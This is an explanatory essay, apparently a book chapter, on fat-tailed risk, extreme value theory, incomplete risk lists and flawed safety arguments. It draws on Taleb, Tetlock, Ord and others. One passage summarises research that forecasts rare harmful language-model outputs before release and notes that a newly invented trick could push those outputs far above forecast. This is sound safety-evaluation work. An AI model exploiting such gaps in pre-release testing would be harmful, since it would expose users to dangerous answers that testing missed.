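Real analysts don't know which kind of distribution they face. Taleb and Pilpel imagine someone behind a veil who runs one of four programs that generate random numbers. This person hands out the numbers but refuses to reveal the program.

| Generator | Possible outcomes | How quickly the average of the numbers settles |
|---|---|---|
| A die | 1 to 6 | Quickly |
| A Gaussian | No limit, but extremes are vanishingly rare | Fairly quickly |
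| A Gaussian with rare jumps | No limit, and a jump can be enormous | Slowly, at an unknown rate |
| A distribution with no stable moments | No limit, and extremes are common | Never |

*Moments* are summary figures such as the average and the variance. Repeated throws of a die soon give a good estimate of its average, because no throw can exceed six. A Gaussian has no such limit, but its extremes are so rare that leaving them out hardly changes the average. The last generator has no true average for the data to approach. For some distributions of this kind, the average of a million draws is as erratic as a single draw.

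A planner should worry that past data may not distinguish a Gaussian distribution from a Gaussian with rare jumps. Suppose a fund gains an average of 1,000 dollars on ordinary days, with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing 2 million dollars. Its true average is a loss of about 1,000 dollars a day. The chance that 1,000 days pass without a jump is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. In that case, the fund's record shows an average daily gain of about 1,000 dollars with a standard error of 316, which is a statistically significant profit by textbook standards. Because every number in the record came from the Gaussian part, no test of those numbers could distinguish this fund from one that never jumps.

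A longer record helps rule out this particular jump. If it came once in 1,000 days on average, the chance of 5,000 clean days would be less than 1 percent, so a record that long makes this rate very implausible. But a jump of 20 million dollars that comes once in 10,000 days has the same expected loss, and the chance of 5,000 clean days would still be 61 percent. For any length of record, there is a rarer and larger jump that the record leaves plausible. This is the strongest argument for the third premise because it needs no assumption about power laws.

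Taleb and Pilpel concede that a record also fails to exclude absurd dangers. In their example, a million coin tosses do not by themselves rule out that the coin will explode like a nuclear bomb on the next toss. We rule that out because of what we know about physics. Whether to take the 20-million-dollar jump seriously therefore depends on knowledge from outside the record, such as whether the fund has borrowed money or sold insurance.

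No one can reliably estimate an average from a generator without stable moments, but its past data usually reveal the problem. A thousand draws from a power law with α = 1 will typically include one about a thousand times the minimum size, and an observer who sees that will at least know to be careful. Taleb and Pilpel say they worry less about generators whose "badness" is obvious than about ones whose past looks good.

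They wrongly treat a generator that changes unpredictably over time as equivalent to one with no moments. If the person behind the veil secretly swaps one loaded die for another, there is no fixed distribution, but every outcome still lies between 1 and 6, so instability alone does not make the size of a shock unlimited.

### The regress

Analysts need a probability distribution to judge their data, but they need data to choose the distribution. This circular problem, described by Taleb and Pilpel, is more serious for the size of shocks than for records of survival. A thousand observations are ample if the process that generates them is Gaussian but nearly worthless if it has rare jumps, and the observations alone may not show which it is. Taleb and Pilpel conclude that risk managers face uncertainty in Knight's sense, where the probabilities are unknown, and that their worst mistake is to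 treat it as risk, where the probabilities are known.

The circularity is only partial, because data can refute a distribution. The American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, and Taleb and Pilpel report that its partners called the loss a "ten sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. Under a Gaussian, the chance of a fall that large on a given day is about 1 in 10^23. Suppose an observer had initially given a one-in-a-million chance to a fatter-tailed distribution that produces such a day once in 10,000 days. After the loss, the fatter-tailed distribution would be more than ten trillion times as likely as the Gaussian, so the observer should conclude that the model behind the "ten sigma" figure was wrong.

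A single huge loss can show that the tail is fatter than the analyst assumed, but no run of moderate losses can show that it is thin. Popper described the same asymmetry for general claims such as "all swans are white", which one counterexample can refute but no number of confirming cases can prove.

Taleb and Pilpel's stronger conclusion, that no meaningful probability is possible, depends on their stated assumption that the analyst knows nothing about the process that generates the data except its past output. That is true of some traders, but a seismologist also knows that a longer fault can produce a stronger earthquake, and an epidemiologist knows that a virus cannot kill more people than exist. Such knowledge can limit the size of a shock where data cannot. Some of these limits are too high to help planners, as when the only limit on a pandemic's deaths is the world's population. Others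 are wrong. Until the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011, many seismologists thought that the fault off north-eastern Japan could not produce one that strong.

### Errors about errors

A related argument starts from the fact that every estimate has a margin of error, which is itself an estimate. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2011) works through what follows for rare events. In a flood-wall version of Taleb's example, the wall stands 6 metres above the average water level, and engineers estimate the standard deviation of the level at 1.5 metres. The top of the wall is then 4 standard deviations above the average, and a Gaussian distribution gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that the water will overtop it.

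Now suppose the true standard deviation, estimated at 1.5 metres, is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8 metres. At 1.2 metres, the chance of overtopping falls to about 1 in 3.5 million. At 1.8 metres, it rises to about 1 in 2,300. The average of these two chances is about 1 in 4,700, nearly seven times the original estimate of 1 in 32,000. The two possible errors are the same size, but the higher standard deviation raises the chance of overtopping by far more than the lower one reduces it, because the chance cannot fall below zero.

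The possible error of a fifth is also an estimate, so it may be too large or too small, and so may any estimate of its own error. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, calculate the effect of 25 layers of such errors. If each layer adds an error of 1 percent, the chance of an event 10 standard deviations from the average rises about 3,300-fold. If each adds 10 percent, it rises by a factor of 3.6 × 10^18. (The paper gives these two figures with the rates swapped, as recalculation shows.) The effect is much smaller closer to the average, where even errors of 10 percent raise the chance of an event 3 standard deviations away less than ninefold.

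If the layers of error never end and the error rate never shrinks, the variance becomes infinite, however small the rate. If each layer's error is smaller than the last, the variance can stay finite. Taleb and Cirillo start with an error of 20 percent and make each later error nine-tenths of the one before. The variance then rises by only 23 percent, but the fourth moment, which depends mainly on the extremes, more than triples.

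Uncertainty about a standard deviation clearly makes extreme events more likely than the best estimate implies. The explosive version of this argument is easier to dispute, because it assumes that the hundredth-order error is as large as the first, and there is no need to accept that. Taleb agrees that an analyst may stop the regress of errors about errors, provided the analyst states that the stopping point is an assumption and does not come from data. That seems right, and it means the analyst's assessment depends on that assumption.

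Statisticians have allowed for part of this uncertainty since 1908, when William Gosset worked out how an unknown standard deviation fattens the tails of the distribution of an estimated average. This effect shrinks as the sample grows, but Taleb argues that doubt about whether the future will resemble the sample does not shrink in that way.

### How much more data a fat tail needs

To compare distributions, Taleb devised a measure called *kappa*, written κ, of how slowly averaging removes error. Let *M*(*n*) be the average distance between the sum of *n* observations and its expected value. For a Gaussian, *M*(*n*) grows in proportion to √*n*. Kappa is the number that makes the following equation true:

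*M*(*n*) / *M*(1) = *n*^(1/(2 − κ)).

κ measures how fast the error in a sum grows as observations are added. A Gaussian has κ = 0. If κ = 1, the error grows as fast as the number of observations *n*, so averaging more of them doesn't make the estimate of the mean more accurate. κ applies to samples of any size, which makes it useful when data are limited. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb criticizes textbook theory for dealing mainly with a single observation or infinitely many, while real samples lie in between.

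The monograph includes a startling figure, that 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 are needed to match 30 from a Gaussian. A Pareto distribution is a power law that holds from its starting point onwards. The figure does not follow from Taleb's own definition. The error in an average of *n* observations is *M*(*n*)/*n*, so the Pareto sample matches the Gaussian one, relative to the error of a single observation, when

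*n*^(1/(2 − κ) − 1) = 30^(−1/2)

*n* = 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)).

For this Pareto distribution, Taleb's values of κ are about 0.46 for sums of two observations, 0.32 for sums of 30 and 0.28 for sums of 100. Because *n* lies between 30 and 100, the right κ is about 0.30, which gives *n* ≈ 62. Raising 30 to the power 1/(1 − κ) instead, with the κ for sums of two, gives the figure of 543.

A check without kappa confirms that 543 is too high. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 that starts at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.866, and its values differ from their mean by 0.444 on average. To match the Gaussian sample, the average error of the sample mean must be smaller than 0.444 by a factor of √30, which is 0.081. That error can never exceed the standard deviation of the sample mean, 0.866/√*n*, which falls to 0.081 when *n* is 114. So 114 observations are certainly enough, and about 60 will do.

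Taleb's general point still holds after the correction, but for fatter tails than this one. At α = 3 an analyst needs only about twice as much data as for a Gaussian. At α = 1.16, the exponent at which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, the error shrinks so slowly that the analyst needs more than 200,000 observations to match the accuracy of 30 Gaussian ones. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on the exponent, and the company with fifty large losses could not distinguish an exponent of 1.8 from one of 3.2.

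### Extreme value theory

The best technical reply to Taleb is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The central limit theorem shows that sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a Gaussian, almost regardless of where the quantities come from. Mathematicians proved a comparable result for extremes in the 1970s. For most ordinary distributions, the amount *y* by which an observation exceeds a high threshold *u* approximately follows one family of curves:

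P(*X* > *u* + *y*, given that *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines the type of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is negative, the largest possible value is σ/|ξ| above the threshold. The analyst no longer has to guess the whole distribution, which answers part of Taleb and Pilpel's regress.

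Dutch engineers relied on this kind of extrapolation after the North Sea flood of 1953. From less than a century of tide records, a government commission estimated the sea level at the Hook of Holland that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year. The estimate was about 5 metres, compared with 3.85 metres in the 1953 flood. The Netherlands built its sea defences to standards based on such figures, which was surely wiser than building to the highest flood on record. But by the rule of three, confirming the probability from experience would take 30,000 years without such a flood, and the climate and the coast would change in that time.

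The theory gives the shape of the curve, but ξ has to be estimated from the few extreme observations available. Suppose an analyst has *k* = 50 of them and estimates ξ at −0.1, which implies that a largest possible shock exists. The standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√*k*, or 0.13, so the 95 percent range runs from about −0.35 to 0.15, which is too wide to tell whether a maximum exists. The theory also assumes that future extremes come from the same distribution as past ones. For the fund that has not yet had its jump, it would fit the Gaussian part very well and put the chance of a 2-million-dollar loss at practically zero.

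### The statisticians reply

*The American Statistician* published several responses to *The Black Swan* in August 2007. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe praised the book but considered much of its criticism of statistics unfounded. Robert Lund found it naive in places and full of overstatement, but thought statisticians had to read it. Aaron Brown, a risk manager, also called it essential reading, but complained that Taleb wrote as if nobody had invented nonparametric methods, which do not assume a particular distribution, or robust estimation, which limits the influence of outliers.

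Taleb later answered that robust statistics cannot create information where there is none. He is right about the largest shocks. Robust estimators give extreme observations less weight, which makes sense when estimating a typical income but defeats the purpose when estimating the largest loss a bank might suffer. But Brown was also right that the book's target was narrower than its rhetoric suggested. By 2008 Taleb was writing that he had never disagreed with statisticians, only with people who use statistical methods without understanding them.

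The t-test, the usual test of whether an average differs from some value, can mislead when the tails are moderately heavy. To address this, Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, applies extreme value theory to the smallest and largest observations and a Gaussian approximation to the average of the rest. In *The American Statistician*, Vogel, Papalexiou and colleagues (2025) warn that most practising statisticians lack the background to deal with heavy tails. They recommend L-moments, which are calculated from differences between ranked observations. One L-moment is half the average gap between two random draws, which stays finite even when the variance is infinite, as long as the average exists. These methods give more reliable estimates of averages and typical spreads, but they do not reveal a jump that has never happened.

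A more promising approach is to find out why the tail is fat. The statistics blog Risk Managed (2024) describes work by John Einmahl and Yi He, who argue that some apparent fat tails, for example in stock returns, come from mixing different conditions. Suppose daily moves are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy days, and one day in ten is stormy. A move of more than 6 up or down then happens on about 1 day in 220, whereas a single Gaussian with the same overall variance would give about 1 in 130,000. Someone who can tell each morning which kind of day it is needs no fat-tailed distribution. The same mathematics applies in the flood-wall example, where not knowing the standard deviation made the tail fatter. This approach helps only with conditions that the analyst has identified.

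### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended losses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's large forecasting tournaments have shown that some people predict political and economic events much better than others, and that training and teamwork help. This seems to contradict Taleb's scepticism. He answers that tournament questions belong to the second quadrant because they are about whether a war will break out or a price will pass a certain level, while a government or an investor has to deal with the size of what follows.

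Forecasters who agree on the probability of a large shock can still disagree widely about its expected size. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the average size of the shocks that exceed a threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Two forecasters might agree that there is a 1 percent chance of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. If the first believes that α is 2, she expects such an epidemic to kill 200,000 people. If the second believes that α is 1.1, he expects it to kill 1.1 million. A tournament that asked only for the probability of exceeding the threshold would score them equally. A hospital system that had prepared for 200,000 deaths might learn that the second forecaster was right only when it was too late to prepare for more.

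Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied to Taleb in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to measure the tails of distributions. They said the aim was to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities better, which required questions that would resolve soon enough to score. They described Tetlock's programme and Taleb's as complementary. Tetlock's tries to catch real threats without raising many false alarms, while Taleb's accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a ruinous threat. They admitted that nobody knows how far their training methods improve judgments about rare, high-impact events.

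They also asked how Taleb can justify extreme precautions without tacitly judging how probable the disasters are. This is the hardest question for Taleb's position. Nobody guards against every conceivable catastrophe, so anyone who spends heavily on preventing pandemics and nothing on preventing exploding coins has ranked the two somehow. Taleb can reply that the ranking depends on the scale of the harm and how it spreads, and doesn't require a precise number. That is fair, but it still relies on a rough judgment of what is possible.

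Tournaments could get closer to the fourth quadrant by asking about several thresholds, such as 100,000, 1 million and 10 million deaths. The answers would describe the tail up to the highest threshold, but they would be hard to score. By the rule of three, an organizer would need about 3,000 independent questions without a single "yes" to show that events rated at 1 in 1,000 are that rare, and there have been far too few pandemics and world wars for that.

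### A tail that behaved

Extrapolation does work in some settings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem that developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face before release. They can test a model on perhaps thousands of requests, but the public will send it billions, so a harmful answer that never appears in testing may appear many times in use.

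For each test request, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would respond in a given harmful way, such as by helping to synthesize a dangerous chemical, rather than counting harmful answers. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but they varied. Extreme value theory predicts how the largest should grow as the number of requests increases. On a suitable scale the relationship is a straight line, so the researchers fitted the line to the highest values in a small sample and extended it. Their forecasts held up for up to a thousand times as many requests as the sample contained.

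The method works because it uses information from near misses. A record of which years had floods provides little information about a rare flood. Daily water levels provide much more, and the probabilities serve as a water level for each request. The fund with rare jumps has nothing comparable to measure, because no ordinary day is closer to a jump than any other.

The forecasts also assume that requests after release come from the same source as the test requests. This may be nearly true for ordinary users asking ordinary questions, but it fails when someone invents a new way to trick the model. The new trick can produce probabilities far above the line, and the test sample would have contained no sign of it.

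## Shocks nobody has listed and models that may be wrong

Hardly anyone would deny the fourth premise of the argument, that nobody can know that a list of possible shocks is complete. For example, a new way of tricking a language model makes forecasts based on old requests unreliable, because nobody anticipated it when collecting them. It is harder to say whether an assessor can allow for shocks they can't name, as a traveller packs spare money without knowing what will go wrong.

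### Why the sum needs every term

An expected value, such as an expected loss, weights each outcome by its probability. The probabilities have to total 100 percent, so the calculation treats the list of outcomes as complete. If the list leaves out a possible disaster, its loss is missing from the sum and the other outcomes get too much probability.

In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a simplified version of the decision, in which a conservationist considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. In an example with invented figures, success is worth 100, failure is worth −10, and she puts the chance of success at 70 percent. Releasing the moth then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67, compared with zero for carrying on as before. She has not considered that the moth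 might turn to native plants, an outcome worth −1,000. If that has a 10 percent chance and the other two outcomes keep their relative odds, the expected value is 0.9 × 67 − 0.1 × 1,000, or about −40. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but the cane toad, which Australia imported in 1935 to eat beetles, became a notorious pest.

An omitted event cannot influence an automated system either. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* proves that when engineers train a system to minimize average loss, a disaster's share of that average shrinks towards zero as its probability does, so the training does practically nothing to prepare the system for it. The proof holds the size of the loss fixed while the probability falls. This restriction matters because, as with the fund's rare jumps, a rarer loss can weigh just as much in the average if it is larger. But a disaster that is missing from the training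 data contributes nothing to the average, however large it would be.

Companies keep lists of risks called risk registers. Jochen Leidner (2015), in *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks*, reports that managers usually draw these up in a meeting, from a blank sheet, and that when companies report risks to regulators, they often copy them from competitors. He notes that nobody can check whether a register is complete, because nobody has a full list of risks to compare it with. He suggests instead having several groups draw up lists by different methods and then having judges review the combined list.

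The overlap between such lists gives a rough estimate of how many dangers they have all missed. If one team lists 40 dangers, another lists 50, and 20 are on both lists, the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all dangers, the total is 100, and the two teams together have found only 70. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. However, people who trained in the same industry tend to think of the same dangers, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of what is missing is too low.

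### A proof that unimaginable events occur

Thomas Santoli and Christoph Siebenbrunner, two mathematicians at Oxford, tried to prove something stronger in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*. They call an event imaginable if the decision maker can connect it to an action, and they define a Black Swan as an event that is not imaginable. They leave out Taleb's requirement that people explain the event afterwards. Their proof has two axioms:

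- The Horatio principle: some event occurs that is so bad that the decision maker cannot imagine a worse one. The name comes from Hamlet's remark that there are more things in heaven and earth than Horatio's philosophy dreams of.
- Murphy's law: for every event that occurs, a worse event also occurs.

By the Horatio principle, there is an event *x* so bad that the decision maker cannot imagine anything worse. By Murphy's law, some event *y* occurs that is worse than *x*, so an event she cannot imagine occurs. Santoli and Siebenbrunner conclude that no computational model of decision-making can take account of every event that occurs.

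The proof is valid, but both axioms are hard to accept. Murphy's law implies that an endless series of ever worse events actually happens. If only finitely many things ever happen to a city, at least one of them is not exceeded by any other, and the axiom is false. People can imagine the end of all life, so the Horatio principle implies that the end of all life would be no worse than something that actually occurs.

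The Horatio principle draws support from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. If choosing a response is a computation, some events might set off a computation that never ends. Santoli and Siebenbrunner concede that Turing's result motivates their axiom but does not prove it. A decision maker can also prevent endless deliberation by setting a deadline. For example, a ship's captain might have a rule that everyone goes to the lifeboats if nobody understands an alarm within five minutes. The captain then has an action for every alarm, including one whose cause nobody has ever conceived. By the paper's definition, the captain can imagine all these causes, which is a strange use of the word. Still, a rule can cover events its author could not have listed, although going to the lifeboats may be the wrong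 response to some of them.

Premise 4 is only that nobody can establish that the list is complete, not that something missing from it will happen. Leidner's observation is enough to support this without the proof. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin add an inductive argument that people who have repeatedly discovered possibilities they had overlooked should expect that they are still overlooking some.

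### An entry for everything else

An obvious fix is to end the list with the entry "anything else". In another example from Steele and Stefánsson, a tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat or go on renting, and considers only whether the rent will rise. It has not occurred to the tenant that the landlord might sell the flat. A catch-all entry would formally include the sale. But to compare renting with buying, the tenant must judge how well each would turn out if "anything else" happened, and has no basis for doing so.

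Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all for unlisted possibilities makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can conceive of all the other ways the world might be, because that seems to require a grasp of the whole set of possibilities. They accept a more modest catch-all that covers whatever a person suspects she has left out. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the standard case against catch-alls and holds that becoming aware of something new means learning to draw finer distinctions. On this view, a tenant who hears of a possible sale splits "anything else" into "a sale" and "anything else again". An assessor who accepts either view may still not know what loss to enter for the catch-all.

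In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø model how people value outcomes that nobody has foreseen. They consider two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen effect. This makes nine combinations of outcomes, of which only four can be fully described. The model gives the unforeseen effect a utility, inferred from a person's choices, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting. This utility may predict which medicine a nervous patient will choose, but it measures only the patient's attitude, and feeling calm about unknown side effects does not make a patient safer from them.

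### Revising after a discovery

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the probability is divided among the rest. This doesn't allow for adding a possibility that was never listed. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) offers a rule for doing so, in which the new possibility takes probability from the old ones but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If the tenant assigned a probability of 60 percent to a rent rise and 40 percent to no rise, and now assigns 20 percent to a sale, the other two fall to 48 and 32 percent. One of the paper's historical examples is syphilis. Europeans already knew that sex could spread disease, but after Columbus's voyages they had to add a consequence that nobody had listed.

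The rule does not tell the tenant how likely a sale is, so the 20 percent has to come from elsewhere. The rule can also go wrong when the discovery changes how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him. Because a party would explain what he saw, the suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. An engineer who learns of a new way for a machine to fail may likewise have to reinterpret every past incident, and then the ratios between the old probabilities should change.

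Even where the rule is right, it applies only after somebody has made the discovery, so a planner cannot use it before an unforeseen shock.

### The chance of something new

People can use past observations to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind not seen before. Turing devised the method while working on German codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a company has recorded 200 outages and 12 of them were the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next outage will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 percent.

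The reason is that each of the 12 unique outages would have been new to someone who knew only the other 199, while none of the remaining 188 would have been. Testing every outage this way gives 12 surprises in 200 tries.

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, treats such a probability as a personal degree of belief. Someone who cannot name the kinds to come can still label them by when they first appear, and so can have beliefs about whether the next will be new. In one family of rules, after *T* observations of *K* different kinds, the chance of a new kind is

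(α*K* + θ) / (*T* + θ).

Here θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the outset, and α how much each past novelty raises the expectation of more. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Under that rule, after 200 outages of 30 kinds, the chance that the next is of a new kind is 1/201, or 0.5 percent. With the same record and the same θ, raising α to 0.4 makes the chance 13/201, or 6.5 percent.

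The Good–Turing estimate does not require choosing an α, but it still assumes that future outages will arise in the same way as past ones. If the company replaces its software, the old record may be of little use for predicting how many new kinds of failure will occur.

Neither method estimates how much damage the next new kind of outage would do. It might be a blown fuse or a fire that destroys the building. The company could look up how much damage each of the 30 kinds did the first time it happened, but 30 figures are few, and if the losses have a fat tail, extrapolating from them is as uncertain as it was for the company with fifty large losses. The record also cannot include an outage that put the company out of business.

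### When the calculation may be wrong

A list can include a disaster and still omit the way it comes about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the chance that matters is

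P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The report supplies only P(*X* given *A*). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(*X*) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would hardly change the total, and neither would a proof that the catastrophe is impossible, since that proof might be flawed too.

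Ord and colleagues used retractions as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. The figure may differ in physics, but physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

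The error at Castle Bravo was in the model. Errors can also lie in the underlying theory or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, partly because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. More careful checking would have caught the confusion over units, but it could not have corrected Kelvin's estimate for a heat source that was still unknown.

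Ord and colleagues applied their formula to two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole or a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and that the Moon and stars have survived. One calculation of this sort put the risk from the New York collider below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

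In 2005, when the New York collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for what Bostrom and others later called the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw was therefore harmless, but nobody could have known that before finding it.

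For the Geneva collider, Ord and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the most anyone should tolerate is 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and concluded that the report should not be the final word. The collider has since run without disaster, but that was the most likely outcome whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

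According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No argument made by people is reliable enough to support that as an overall figure. Mangano's written case, with Steven Giddings, was better than the number suggests because it had three layers:

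- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. The ones that cosmic rays make would then have got stuck in the Earth long ago.
- If they were stable and neutral as well, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If the layers are independent, the chance that all of them are flawed is far smaller than the chance that one is. But all the layers rely on present-day physics, so they may share a weakness, as did the paired safety programs that failed on the same inputs.

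A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their own method is wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk still becomes about one in 10 million.

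The hardest term to estimate is P(*X* given not *A*), which they admit is mostly guesswork. A flawed argument for safety is not an argument for danger, so someone who discovers the flaw should perhaps go back to whatever chance of catastrophe seemed right before reading the report. If that was one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is about two in a billion, only double the report's figure. The formula therefore shows that an extremely small estimate cannot be accepted on its own, but not how much to raise it.

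The term for a flawed argument works like the tenant's "anything else", but has the advantage that its consequence is known. For example, an engineer who cannot list every way a dam might burst can still work out which villages the water would reach.

### Is total ignorance rare?

Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think that talk of black swans encourages people to give up. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, a paper about the use of mathematics in finance, divide uncertainty into five levels:

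1. Complete certainty, as in the physics of Newton's planets.
2. Known odds, as in an honest casino that posts them.
3. Unknown but fixed odds, as in an honest casino where players must work them out from experience.
4. Odds that no amount of data can fully reveal, as in a casino that may be dishonest and sometimes changes its rules.
5. Total ignorance, which neither data nor harder thinking can remedy.

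They consider the fifth level an exception and argue that research moves things out of it. Three thousand years ago, people saw eclipses as mysterious omens. Astronomers can now predict even a type of total eclipse that happens only 49 times in 10,000 years. A coin toss seems random, yet researchers have built a machine that makes a coin land the same way up every time. Rare events can therefore be predictable, though someone who had only a record of how often they happened would find them hard to predict.

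In the eclipse example, people had already noticed the event and wanted to explain it, but nobody has a reason to study an event that isn't on any list. Lo and Mueller recognize this problem in a remark about August 2007, when many funds using similar computerized trading strategies suffered large losses within days. They say that people sometimes understand a strategy only after such an event.

Lo and Mueller's example of total ignorance is weaker than they suggest. In September 2008, American regulators suddenly banned short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, in a list of companies that grew to 799. Lo and Mueller say that nobody could have modelled this reaction. But the regulators had restricted one form of short selling in the shares of 19 financial firms that July, and the New York Stock Exchange had briefly banned the practice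 in 1931. A trader could not have calculated the probability of a wider ban but could have included it in a list of possible shocks. If this case is typical, they are right that total ignorance is rare. Premise 4 still holds, because a nearly complete list can omit the event that ruins the plan.

### Events that someone had described

Many shocks that surprise decision makers have already been described in print. Leidner helped develop software that searches news archives for sentences linking a company to a danger. For Starbucks, it found civil unrest. The link looked like a mistake, but it came from a report that protesting students had used one of the cafés to organize a demonstration. Managers would probably not have thought of this risk themselves.

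Climate change is a more serious example. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, nobody counted the effect on the climate as a reason to prefer it to coal. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had published a calculation in 1896 of how much doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth, but the people choosing a power source did not know of this possibility.

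Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand, without further research or reflection. By that standard, a warning in a journal the planner has never read does not make the planner aware. Lo and Mueller describe a similar gap inside financial firms. When analysts know only the models and senior managers know only the business, one group may never learn of a danger that the other understands.

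Even a warning that reaches the right people does not protect them by itself. In the earlier notation, adding a shock *x* to the list can change what people know about a strategy *s*, but it does not change the loss *L(s, x)*. A bank that writes "sudden withdrawal of deposits" in its risk register and keeps the same reserves will lose just as much when the depositors leave. The entry could do harm if staff assume from it that somebody is dealing with the problem.

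An organization also cannot act on every danger that somebody has described. If a company's register lists 5,000 dangers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will happen within five years. If the company can prepare for only 50 of them and has no idea which are more likely, there is a 99 percent chance that the first to happen will be one it listed but did not prepare for.

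## How resilience assessments fared when a shock came

The American government recognised the danger of a fall in house prices long before 2008, and the law required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold enough capital to survive one. The two companies buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against losses when borrowers default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, ran a stress test every quarter to calculate how they would fare in a chosen bad scenario. Based on the figures they reported, both companies passed every test. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury later put in $187.5 billion.

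The argument that every assessment of robustness is conditional rests on four premises. Robustness is relative to chosen shocks and a chosen measure, survival so far proves little, past data do not determine the size of the next shock, and nobody can know that a list of shocks is complete. If the argument explains real failures, at least one of these premises should account for the gap between each assessment and what happened. In some cases, though, the gap arose because people did the assessment badly or ignored it.

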